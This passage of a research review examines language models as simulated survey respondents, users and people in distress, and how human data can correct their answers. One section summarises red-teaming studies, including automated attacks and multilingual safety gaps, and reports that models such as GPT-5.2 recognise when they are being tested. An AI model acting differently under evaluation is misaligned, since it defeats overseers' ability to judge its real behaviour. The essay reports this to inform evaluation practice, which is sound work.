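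The table shows how many turns in 30 contained some of these behaviours, averaged over 300 conversations. GPT-4.1 wrote one turn per request. The last column is for a version that was fine-tuned, or trained further, on 1,450 human conversations.

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear intent, such as "maybe" when asked to agree or disagree | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
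| Evasive answer | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Interruption | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Misunderstanding | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |

GPT-4.1 never produced the unclear "maybe" by default, though it is the behaviour closest to a survey respondent's doubt. The exact figure for humans is uncertain because the judge, o4-mini, flagged 42 unclear turns in a sample where human annotators flagged about 10 on average. But over-flagging can't explain GPT-4.1's count of zero, since it would only raise the count.

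Kamoi and colleagues then listed the ten behaviours for the model and told it to include them as often as they occurred in the preceding conversation. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how collaborative the speakers were, people scored 5.7. The instruction lowered GPT-4.1's score from 8.6 to 1.3 and Claude Opus 4's from 9.9 to 1.4. The same instruction had almost no effect when GPT-4.1 wrote all 30 turns in one request, where the model scored 9.4.

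Even a score near the human one can be misleading. GPT-5.1 scored 4.5 with the instruction, compared with 5.7 for humans, but one of its academic meetings consists of colleagues repeatedly misunderstanding a professor. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 matched the human score, but some of its business meetings turn into strings of "That's right", "Alright" and "Okay".

CoCoEval provides little evidence about fillers because Kamoi and colleagues used o4-mini to remove fillers, disfluencies and unnecessary repetitions from two of the six sets of human conversations before the comparison. They did this so that these "artifacts" wouldn't affect the analysis. That is reasonable in a study of misunderstandings and interruptions, but it also shows how easily data cleaning can remove fillers from a dataset.

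The pattern was similar when GPT-4.1 played a chatbot's user in 25 conversations. Real users kept disagreeing in 0.92 turns per conversation, compared with 0.20 for simulated users. Users can also show dissatisfaction by leaving, which earlier models rarely did. In Ivey, Kumar and colleagues' *Real or Robotic?* (2024), nine simulators continued the conversation between 87% and 99% of the time, and all did worse than chance at predicting which conversations the real users had ended.

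### Training on real hesitation

Researchers can test the training-data explanation by adding recorded talk to what a model is trained on and seeing what changes. Wang and colleagues did this with English and Japanese conversations whose transcripts kept the fillers and backchannels. They trained some models to guess a hidden filler from the words around it, others to predict the next word, and others to predict when the speaker would change.

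They then examined the lists of numbers each model uses to represent a word in context. After training, the different uses of a sound such as "uh-huh" formed more distinct clusters, and the models' own utterances became more like people's. The training therefore helped the models distinguish these uses, but a distinct cluster needn't correspond to a degree of doubt.

Silem, Fleig and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Spoken Language Features in Conversational Models*, separated how often models produce fillers from where they put them. They recorded which type of word, such as a verb or a conjunction, came before each filler and compared the model's pattern with that of human speakers:

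placement score = exp(−Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)])

Here P(x) is the share of the model's fillers that follow word type x, and Q(x) is the human share. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical. If people put half their fillers after verbs and half after conjunctions, and a model puts 90% after verbs and 10% after conjunctions, the model scores 0.69.

A small French model produced 4.1 fillers per 100 words before any training on conversation, not far from the 3.3 in the human reference recordings, but its score for filler placement was only 0.25. Fine-tuning raised that score to 0.80 and the filler rate slightly, to 4.8. After fine-tuning, 42% of the model's turns were feedback such as "okay", compared with 21% in the conversations it had trained on.

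For English, the human reference was again Switchboard, where Silem and colleagues counted only 0.25 fillers per 100 words. Clark and Fox Tree reported 2.9 for the same collection. Either the transcripts had lost most of their fillers or the lower count missed them, so a model could match this benchmark and still produce "uh" far too rarely.

These models were small and old, and a current one would probably place its fillers better. But the score would still compare only the words before each filler, so a model could get a perfect 1 by inserting "uh" after the right conjunctions without ever changing its answers.

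### Hesitation by formula

*SpokenUS*, by Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026), describes a user simulator that speaks to voice assistants, with interruptions, emotional tones and disfluencies. Its training data are mostly written customer-service and booking dialogues that the researchers converted to speech. These dialogues contained few hesitations, so they added more using rules.

The first step decides which utterances will be disfluent, using a formula from Elizabeth Shriberg's research:

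P(disfluent) = 1 − bᴸ

L is the number of words, and b is the chance that any one word is fluent. Lee and colleagues set b to 0.9453, a value from recordings of customers making travel arrangements. The formula treats each word as an independent risk, so the chance that a ten-word utterance is fluent is 0.9453¹⁰, or about 0.57, which leaves a 43% chance of disfluency. That chance is 11% for a two-word reply and 68% for 20 words.

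The second step picks one of six types at random:

- a filler, such as "uh"
- a discourse marker, such as "you know"
- an editing phrase, such as "I mean"
- a repetition
- a restart
- a correction, such as "Monday, Tuesday"

Each type of disfluency is equally likely to be chosen, unlike in ordinary speech. Fillers made up 79% of the disfluencies in the Dutch survey interviews but are only a sixth of those chosen here, so a ten-word utterance has about a 7% chance of getting an "uh".

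The third step is to place the disfluency. Corrections always replace a detail the assistant needs, such as a date or a number of guests. The other types go within two words of such a detail half the time, and anywhere in the utterance the other half. Lee and colleagues base this on evidence that people stumble more when they have to give precise information.

None of these steps uses information about how sure the customer is. In a correction such as "Monday, no, Tuesday", Tuesday is the customer's real choice and a language model makes up Monday. A person who says "three, no, two" may have considered three. The simulated customer never considered Monday, so an assistant that offered it as an alternative would be responding to hesitation that didn't exist.

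The finished simulator produces its own disfluencies from what it learned in the dialogues instead of running the formula. Roughly one dialogue in ten was a recording of real people, so it may have picked up some genuine patterns too.

Listeners gave SpokenUS an average of 4.06 out of 5 for naturalness, flow and realistic behaviour, compared with 3.67 for recordings of people pursuing the same goals. Since a simulator can hardly be more realistic than real people, the ratings must partly reflect something else, such as clearer audio or a livelier manner.

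SpokenUS seems useful for its intended purpose. Lee and colleagues scored how accurately an assistant recorded the customer's details by the end of the call. When the assistant was given automatic transcripts of the speech instead of the exact text, its score fell by 24.3 points with SpokenUS and by 3.7 with a simulator built on a general-purpose speech model. Assistants tended to accept transcription errors without checking, particularly near a disfluency. A developer can fix that fault whether or not the customer was really unsure.

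### A test for added cues

An "uh" tells a researcher something about the stability of an answer only if answers with an "uh" change more or less often than answers without one:

P(change | "uh") ≠ P(change | no "uh")

The Dutch students passed this test, changing 9.8% of their disfluent answers and 2.1% of their fluent ones. In the earlier example, people changed about 60 of 1,000 answers. If someone removed every disfluency and put them back into 500 answers at random, the disfluent and fluent halves would each contain about 30 changed answers, or 6%. The recording would have as many "uh"s as before and might sound just as natural, but an interviewer who checked only the disfluent half would find half of the unstable answers instead of 82%.

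Bayes' rule gives the general reason:

P(change | "uh") = P(change) × P("uh" | change) / P("uh")

Random insertion makes an "uh" equally likely whether or not the answer will change, so the last two terms cancel and hearing the "uh" doesn't affect the estimate.

A rule that adds disfluencies based on answer length could appear to track confusion by accident. Confused respondents tend to describe their situation instead of saying yes or no, so their answers are longer and would get more disfluencies. Those disfluencies would add no information beyond the length, which is already visible in the transcript. A fair test would compare answers of the same length to the same question, and repeat the question to the simulated respondent in a new session without its first answer. Lee and colleagues didn't need such a test for their purpose, but a market researcher would need one to interpret a simulated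 customer's "uh".

### Hedges and repeated answers

A defender of simulated respondents can reply that the cues needn't be random, because they could be based on the model's uncertainty. If a model answers "two" in 12 of 20 attempts and "three" in the other eight, a program could add an "uh" to mark the answer as unstable. It could also use the probabilities the model assigns to each option. Answers with an "uh" would then change more often when the researcher asked again, so the cue would pass the test.

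It would be simpler if the model's own hedges already did this. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, checked 13 models on 11 sets of tasks. For each sentence in a response, they had the model answer the same question several more times and measured its confidence as:

confidence = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict the sentence / number of new answers)

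If three of ten new answers contradict "I think it was Vienna", the confidence is 0.7. Liu and Cohan then averaged the confidence of all the sentences containing "I think" to find out what that model means by the phrase. This standard is generous, since a model can say "perhaps" when it is nearly certain and still do well if it does so consistently.

Within one set of tasks, the averages were fairly stable and predicted the confidence of new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A researcher who worked out what GPT-5's "probably" meant on one kind of question couldn't safely use that value on another.

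Different hedges also conveyed similar levels of confidence. The spread in average confidence across hedges, as a fraction of the mean, was 0.16 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini's mean were 0.8, its hedges would typically differ from that by about 0.06, so distinguishing "perhaps" from "probably" would add little.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across sets of tasks when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. When they left it out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for one of the smaller models. Whether a model hedges at all therefore seems more informative than which hedge it uses.

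Ulmer and colleagues tested whether five commercial models' hedges matched the correctness of their answers. The results ranged from a perfect match to the reverse, with more confident wording on wrong answers. Liu and Cohan's repeated sampling measures something different, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Repeated sampling is more relevant for opinions, which have no correct answer.

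People aren't a perfect standard either. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean a probability anywhere from 17% to 89%. But a researcher can ask a person what they meant.

### Whose doubt it is

Even if a model's hedges perfectly matched how much its answers varied across repeated runs, they would express uncertainty about what a person with a given profile would say, not the person's own uncertainty.

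Suppose a persona describes a 47-year-old woman, and the model's answers about a carbon tax split 60 to 40. As with the polls, the split may only mean the profile fits both firm supporters and firm opponents. The real woman may have supported the tax for twenty years, in which case the program would add an "uh" to an answer she would give without hesitation.

Suppose the researcher adds the woman's answer from last month, which was "yes", and the split becomes 95 to 5. The model's uncertainty has almost disappeared, but if she was torn over the tax because of her heating bill, she still is. More data about a person tends to make a digital twin's answers more consistent, whether or not the person's own answers are, so the twin with the most data might show the least uncertainty on the questions over which she wavers.

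The two kinds of doubt could still be related, since questions that divide people with similar backgrounds may also be the ones individuals find difficult. Park and colleagues' participants answered the same survey twice, so researchers could check whether each twin's answers varied most on the questions where its human counterpart's answer changed. They could also train a model on such repeated answers to predict how likely each answer is to change.

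If that worked, a pollster could use an "uh" based on the prediction to identify answers to treat with caution. But the "uh" would be a forecast drawn from other people's changes of mind, and it wouldn't show that this woman was thinking about her heating bill.

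## Red-teaming with simulated people

A simulated attacker can expose a real fault in a chatbot without resembling a real person. But developers also use models to play people a chatbot might harm, such as a teenager in distress, and to judge whether the chatbot's replies are harmful. In those roles, it matters much more that the model talks or judges as people do.

### Human and automated testers

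Early red-teaming relied on people. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 American crowdworkers to make Anthropic's chatbots behave badly, and collected 38,961 attempts. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of them. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, instead had a model write half a million questions for a chatbot at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A second model judged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) offensive. When the researchers trained the question-writer to provoke more offensive replies, it succeeded over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier automated methods usually produced attacks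 that were either varied or effective, but not both.

Perez and colleagues also compared the model's questions with ones that paid people had written for an earlier dataset. With a different training setting, the model's questions were about as varied as the human ones and about as likely to provoke an offensive reply. But the researchers measured variety by how much wording the questions shared, so a thousand differently worded questions about one harm would count as varied. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2% to 19% of the model's. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two methods find different failures.

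Human red-teamers have blind spots too. Ganguli and colleagues' models could write computer code, but none of the crowdworkers tried to misuse this ability. The researchers' own informal testing found kinds of failure that were missing from the crowdworkers' data.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that automated testers now do better than people on most set challenges, although people sometimes do better when a challenge calls for creativity. Gaikwad, an independent researcher, argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) that such challenges measure how thoroughly a tester searches an existing list of harms, but can't show whether the list is complete. Gaikwad compares this to a problem with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously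 low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

Gaikwad checked whether English tests leave a similar gap by giving a small open model 75 requests from a standard list, in English and in five other languages. The model gave no unsafe replies in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. A program did the translating and another model judged the replies, so some of these 35 may be errors.

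This supports the claim that the list was too narrow, but no human testers took part. An automated search found the extra failures easily once Gaikwad had decided where to look. None of these studies compared people and models directly by giving both the same chatbot, the same budget and no list, then counting the kinds of failure each found.

### Personas as testers

Giving the tester a persona can widen an automated search. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) rewrites test messages from the viewpoint of either a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user. This raised the success rate by up to 144% over an earlier automated method without making the messages less varied. An increase of that size would raise a 10% success rate to about 24%.

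The comparison was with another program, so it doesn't show whether a simulated nurse finds the failures a real nurse would notice. The polling results give some reason for doubt, because models often exaggerate what is typical of a persona. In a follow-up with the same name, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), people write the personas themselves and work alongside the model, so a nurse could add a worry from her own ward. Eleven practitioners tried this version, which is enough to learn whether they find it useful but not which failures it misses.

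### Whether a failure exists and how often people meet it

A developer may want to know how a chatbot responds when someone discloses that they may harm themselves. Some people say so plainly, but others write something like "I guess things have been kind of a lot lately", perhaps because they are unsure, embarrassed or reluctant to alarm anyone.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The chatbot responds well to 95% of plain disclosures and 50% of hedged ones. Simulated users speak plainly 90% of the time, and real people 30%.

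| | Plain | Hedged | Good responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 90% | 10% | 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 50% = 90.5% |
| Real people | 30% | 70% | 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 50% = 63.5% |

In 1,000 simulated conversations, about 100 disclosures are hedged, and the chatbot handles about 50 of those badly. Reading these conversations is enough to reveal that the chatbot has trouble with hedging. But the test greatly underestimates how often real people would get a poor response. The developer would expect 95 poor responses per 1,000 disclosures, when the actual number would be 365.

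The error is the difference in how often the two groups speak plainly, multiplied by the difference in how well the chatbot copes:

(0.90 − 0.30) × (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.27

Whether simulated users disclose things directly or indirectly matters only if the chatbot handles one kind of disclosure worse than the other. The developer therefore needs to know whether chatbots do worse with indirect disclosures and whether simulated users make too few of them.

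### How chatbots respond to different disclosures

Whether a model acknowledges suicide risk can depend heavily on what the person discloses. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the chance that the model acknowledged a risk in its first reply was 85% when the message mentioned past self-injury and 27% when it mentioned past suicidal thoughts. Both disclosures are serious and neither is necessarily hedged, so this is only indirect evidence for the example. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) is more relevant, because people often express suicidal thoughts through hints and metaphors, and the models it tested had considerable difficulty identifying them.

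A chatbot can notice the hint and still reply unsafely. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and found that risky replies came mainly from not attending to the disclosure, but also from refusing to engage. Telling the models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more, but didn't reliably make their replies safer. Giving them a protocol written by clinicians made their replies safer. A test that only checks whether a chatbot spots indirect language would miss unsafe replies from chatbots that do spot it.

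### Simulated people in distress

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked whether simulated users disclose their distress as instructed. The researchers work for Spring Health, a mental-health company that developed the test. Clinicians wrote ten profiles, each specifying a level of suicide risk and a low, moderate or high level of disclosure. Three models played these profiles in 90 conversations with chatbots, and three clinicians rated each conversation.

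The clinicians' risk ratings matched the profile 72% of the time. When they didn't match, the clinicians nearly always saw less risk than the researchers had intended. Their disclosure ratings matched only 36.5% of the time. With three levels, random guesses would match about a third of the time, so the instruction seems to have had little effect on how openly the simulated users talked. Most mismatches were by one level, and they were about evenly split between too much disclosure and too little.

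A developer might believe that a third of the simulated users in a test were guarded when they weren't. Reweighting the results to match real people would then use the wrong labels, which could distort the frequency estimate.

Clinicians rated the simulated users an average of 3.4 out of 5 for how realistic they were as people with mental-health problems, and 2.9 for how realistically they communicated. Some clinicians said the simulated users repeated themselves. In an earlier round, described in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians found the simulated users highly realistic, but that round covered only a small set of conversations.

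Newer simulators give clinicians more control. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) lets them vary how much a simulated teenager reveals, whether the teenager accepts help, or how the teenager reacts when the chatbot refuses something. Four clinicians read ten conversations to compare how closely two candidate simulators sounded like a teenager. *SimAI* (2026) builds simulated patients from a network of linked thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations, and each turn of the conversation activates a different part of the network. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the patients and rated them more authentic than those from other simulators.

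Clinicians' ratings are useful, but clinicians mostly know how patients talk to clinicians, and people may talk quite differently to a chatbot late at night. Although the simulated users in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) drew on 40 documented cases, their messages were stylised compared with real chat logs. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) also cautions that its simulated users are not calibrated against real patients.

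None of these studies compared simulated people in distress with real ones using the same chatbot, with good reason, since nobody should ask people at risk to try a chatbot that may respond badly. But researchers can study conversations that have already happened. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a framework for comparing simulated and real users on features such as emotion, self-disclosure, and errors and disfluencies in their writing.

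### Evidence from real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a comparison. The researchers ran four published safety tests on Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and examined 20,000 of its conversations with real users. Several of them work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. On two of the four tests, Ash and general-purpose models all scored close to 100%, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them.

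Real users were often less direct than test questions. One had invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours stood for how close they were to acting. A separate program that scans messages for risk didn't flag the code when the user brought it up again, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and gave details of crisis services.

Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that the scanning program had missed, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. This suggests that a good system may do much better with indirect language than the invented 50%. But clinicians in this part of the study saw only conversations that a model judge had already flagged, so the count omits any that were too indirect for the judge to detect.

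To look for those, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six concerned suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six. But six is a very small sample, and even the chatbot in the example, which succeeds 63.5% of the time, would succeed in all six about 7% of the time (0.635⁶).

The study can't show how far the tests misjudged Ash, because the researchers tested the model alone, while real users had the full product with its extra safeguards. The researchers also measured different things in the tests and in the conversations.

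Developers with many users can avoid simulating people's messages altogether. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow it, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
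4. Count how often the replies contain each kind of failure, and use that rate as the forecast.

The method keeps the user's own words, including any hedges they typed. Among failures that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For failures of that kind, predictions based on those prompts were right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the new method.

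The forecasts could still be far off. One failure in GPT-5.4 turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted, and across all the categories the method did no better than assuming that nothing would change. The method is also poorly suited to very rare failures. If something goes wrong once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Red-teaming with unrealistic testers is more useful for such failures because it can look for them on purpose. Finally, the method needs earlier conversations, which a new service doesn't have.

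### When the model recognises a test

A chatbot may behave differently if it can tell that the user is artificial. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that if a model recognises a test and acts on this, its behaviour in the test could stop being a guide to its behaviour in real use.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the tests as tests, depending on the type, and misclassified 5.4% of the real conversations as tests. When the model wasn't asked, its reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in two groups of tests designed to reveal misbehaviour, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

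These were coding, exam and misbehaviour tests, often recognisable from their format, and none used simulated users of the kind described here. Long, tidy and unfailingly polite messages from a simulated distressed teenager would probably also reveal that the conversation is a test, but that needs its own experiment. If the chatbot in the example responded more carefully to users who seemed artificial, the 95% and 50% would be too high as well.

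### Disagreement about what is harmful

Any failure rate also depends on who decides what counts as a failure. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the crowdworkers' attempts, agreement on which had succeeded was only poor to fair.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) was built to record such disagreement instead of removing it. Its conversations came from people who tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. *SimBench* (2025) reprints one in which a person says they are fine and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." The reply could be considerate, or it could discourage someone who needs to talk.

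In the smaller of the two DICES collections, 104 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A safety expert also labelled each conversation and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and the reverse happened in 4%. The chatbot's failure rate would therefore be 26 percentage points higher by the expert's standard than by the majority's.

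A single label also hides how many people objected. If 45 of the 104 raters think a reply is unsafe, the majority label is "safe", the same as if nobody had objected. A model judge that returns one verdict per reply hides this too, and leaves no individual ratings to check.

Adding more model judges helps only partly. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of samples, and cites earlier research in which models disagreed less than people did. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports that model judges were fairly reliable on obvious harms such as violence but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. In those fields, a reply can look harmless to a judge that doesn't know the subject.

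Model judges do better when they and the clinicians work from detailed rules. Bentley and colleagues gave clinicians and four model judges the same 30-item form. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, and the models' agreement with the clinicians' consensus ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. The models still missed 15% to 23% of the cases the clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

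The clinicians had trained together on the form, and their ratings in the earlier round had been inconsistent. Their agreement shows that people can learn to apply these rules in the same way, but other clinicians, or people who have been suicidal themselves, might have written different rules. Even these clinicians sometimes disagreed, most often over whether a response was best practice or potentially very harmful.

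*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes separate model judges for 30 demographic groups, such as Asian women of Generation X, each told to rate AI-generated images from its group's perspective. This could bring back some of the disagreement between groups. But each judge gives an image only one score, even though two Asian women of the same generation can disagree about it.

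## Correcting simulated answers with human data

Researchers who have collected some human answers can use them in two ways. They can check that simulated answers look similar and then trust new simulations, which *This human study did not involve human subjects* calls heuristic validation. Or they can measure the error in the simulated answers and remove it, which is known as statistical correction or, in that paper, statistical calibration.

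### What a good match proves

To validate simulated answers heuristically, some researchers compare the size or direction of experimental effects, others ask judges to tell human answers from simulated ones, and others rely on an expert's impression that the simulated answers are plausible.

In the largest comparison of experimental effects, Cui and colleagues reran 156 psychology and management experiments on language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. The rates varied by model. If a single model had both of these rates, a significant simulated effect would be no evidence that the human effect was significant, because the model would be about equally likely to produce one whether or not the human effect was significant.

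A model with a much better record could still fail on a new question, because its record may depend on having the old studies and their results in its training data. Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 comparisons of models and people, and only one tested new scenarios.

Small errors can also lead to a wrong conclusion if they differ between groups. As with the opinion polls, a model can get the overall average nearly right and still exaggerate the gap between groups. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced regression estimates that were off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

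Manning and Horton made past performance more informative by defining a complete set of scenarios in advance and testing a random sample of them on people. This gives a fair estimate of the model's average accuracy across the set, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios. But a model with an average error of 3 points over 200 questions could still be wrong by 15 points on the question a client cares about.

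### How the correction works

Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of adults support a policy. She interviews 200 randomly chosen adults, and a model predicts each one's answer from a profile. The model also predicts answers for 5,000 other profiles from the same population.

| | Support |
|---|---|
| Model's answers for the 5,000 other profiles | 60% |
| Model's answers for the 200 people interviewed | 58% |
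| The 200 people's own answers | 46% |

The model is 12 points too high for the people she can check, so she takes 12 points off its estimate for everyone else and gets 48%. If Y is a person's answer, f is the model's answer for that person, and the bars mean averages, the formula is:

corrected estimate = f̄ (5,000 profiles) + [Ȳ − f̄] (200 people)

Over many repetitions, this estimate averages to E(f) + E(Y) − E(f) = E(Y), the true human average. The model's average error cancels out no matter how large it is.

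The same sum in a different order shows what the simulations contribute:

46% + (60% − 58%) = 48%

The pollster starts with the human result. The model's answers suggest that her 200 people are slightly less supportive than the population, so she adjusts for an unlucky draw. This makes sense only if the model has some ability to tell supporters from opponents. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, can therefore give the adjustment a weight, λ:

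estimate = Ȳ + λ × [f̄ (5,000 profiles) − f̄ (200 people)]

With λ = 1 she gets 48%, with λ = 0.5 she gets 47%, and with λ = 0 she ignores the model and reports 46%.

### How many people the simulations are worth

The best weight is the one that makes the estimate least variable. Let n be the number of people and N the number of separate simulated answers. Let σ_Y and σ_f be the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, and ρ the correlation between them for the same people. The variance of the estimate is:

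σ_Y²/n − 2λρσ_Yσ_f/n + λ²σ_f²(1/n + 1/N)

This is smallest when λ = ρσ_Y / [σ_f(1 + n/N)]. Putting that value back in gives:

variance = (σ_Y²/n) × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

The first part is the variance from interviewing people alone, and the second part is the fraction of that variance that remains after adding simulated answers. With 200 people, 5,000 simulated answers and a correlation of 0.5, that fraction is 1 − 0.25/1.04 = 0.76. The estimate is then as precise as one from interviewing about 263 people (200/0.76) without simulated answers. The table compares the best weight with full weight (λ = 1), assuming that human and simulated answers have the same spread.

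| Correlation | 200 people count as, full weight | 200 people count as, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 122 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 192 | 263 |
| 0.8 | 455 | 520 |

If a weak model's answers are given full weight, the correction removes their bias but adds so much noise that the pollster would do better to ignore the model. At the best weight, the model can't make the estimate worse, but it may barely improve it. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.20 with their human counterparts. At that correlation, adding twins to a survey of 200 people would improve precision as much as surveying 8 more people.

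When simulated and human answers have a correlation of 0.5, the first 5,000 simulated answers reduce the pollster's margin of error from 6.9 points to 6.0. Generating more hardly changes it, because even an unlimited supply would raise the effective sample size only from 263 to 267.

Whether the gain is worth paying for depends on prices. Suppose an interview costs $3 and a simulated answer costs 1 cent. The 200 interviews and 5,200 simulated answers then cost $652. At a correlation of 0.5, the pollster gets the precision that $790 of interviews would give. At 0.2, she gets the precision that $624 of interviews would give, so she should have spent the $52 for simulated answers on 17 more interviews. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) have published *mixedsubjects*, a software package that helps researchers divide an experiment's budget between people and predictions.

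### What has to be true

Above all, the human respondents must be a random sample of the population the pollster wants to describe. Suppose the model overstates support by 14 points among younger adults and 2 points among older ones, and the population is half young. The pollster should subtract 8 points. If 80% of her sample is young because she recruited online, she will subtract 11.6 points, and her estimate will be 3.6 points too low. She can reweight the sample if she knows how it differs from the population, but only for characteristics she has measured.

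The 5,000 profiles must also come from that population, and the model must not have trained on the 200 answers. The pollster should use the same model and prompt for both groups, or the error she measures in one may not apply to the other. This is difficult with commercial models because developers update them without notice, as Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*.

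Other corrections use the human answers differently. Ludwig and colleagues train a second statistical model to predict the error for each kind of respondent, then subtract the predicted error from each simulated answer. This would handle the difference between younger and older adults if there are enough of both to learn from. Guerdan and colleagues combine reweighting with a model of the answers, and their estimate remains valid if either part is right.

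All these methods can still miss the true value in a single small sample. The pollster also has to estimate the best weight from her 200 people, so she may choose a poor one.

### Gains in real data

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, propose treating human answers as the gold standard and model predictions as observations that may be informative. They tested this by adding 100,000 simulated decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, a correlation of about 0.35 would produce this gain. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human answers from each of two large social surveys and gained up to 14%.

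In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (September 2026), Wang, Hunt and colleagues tested whether digital twins could let researchers conduct fewer interviews. They analysed 12 behavioural experiments that both people and their twins had completed. The twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini and drew on answers to more than 500 questions.

An experiment compares people in different conditions, so a twin that only predicts the effect of the condition adds nothing to the correction. To help, it has to predict who will answer higher or lower than others in the same condition. The table gives three of the results, with effects in standard deviations.

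| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation within conditions | Largest possible cut in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (the same choice in different words) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
| Myside bias (favouring one's own side) | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 2.9% |
| Proportion dominance (caring about the share saved, not the number) | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 6.7% |

The framing twins came fairly close to the human effect, so heuristic validation would favour them, but they contained almost no information about individuals. The proportion dominance twins got the direction of the effect wrong but were the most useful of the 12 for correction, because human data can fix a wrong average. The median correlation was only 0.028.

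Wang and colleagues then considered a study with 90% of its planned participants and asked whether twins could make up the rest. This requires a correlation of at least √(1 − 0.9) = 0.316, which no experiment reached. At each study's actual size, the twins failed to make up the shortfall in all 500 trials for every experiment.

The twins' profiles may have had little to do with these tasks, so Wang and colleagues tried questions about how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where knowing a person's own party should help. Of the six models they used, GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, at 0.22. The largest reduction in variance was 6.9%, with a weight calculated from the complete human sample. When they estimated the weight from smaller samples, the variance often increased.

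Correcting the averages worked much better. GPT-4.1-mini's estimates for a second group of people started 46.6 points away from the original human results, and correcting them with 500 human answers from the original study brought them to within 3.5 points. But the second group never answered these questions, so nobody knows whether the corrected estimates are accurate for that group.

Better models should raise these correlations, but only up to a limit, because people answer inconsistently. If half the variance in answers comes from whatever was on people's minds that day, a model that perfectly captured everything lasting about them would have a correlation of √0.5 ≈ 0.71. The pollster's 200 people would then count as about 385, compared with 5,200 if the model could predict every answer perfectly.

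### What the human data never contained

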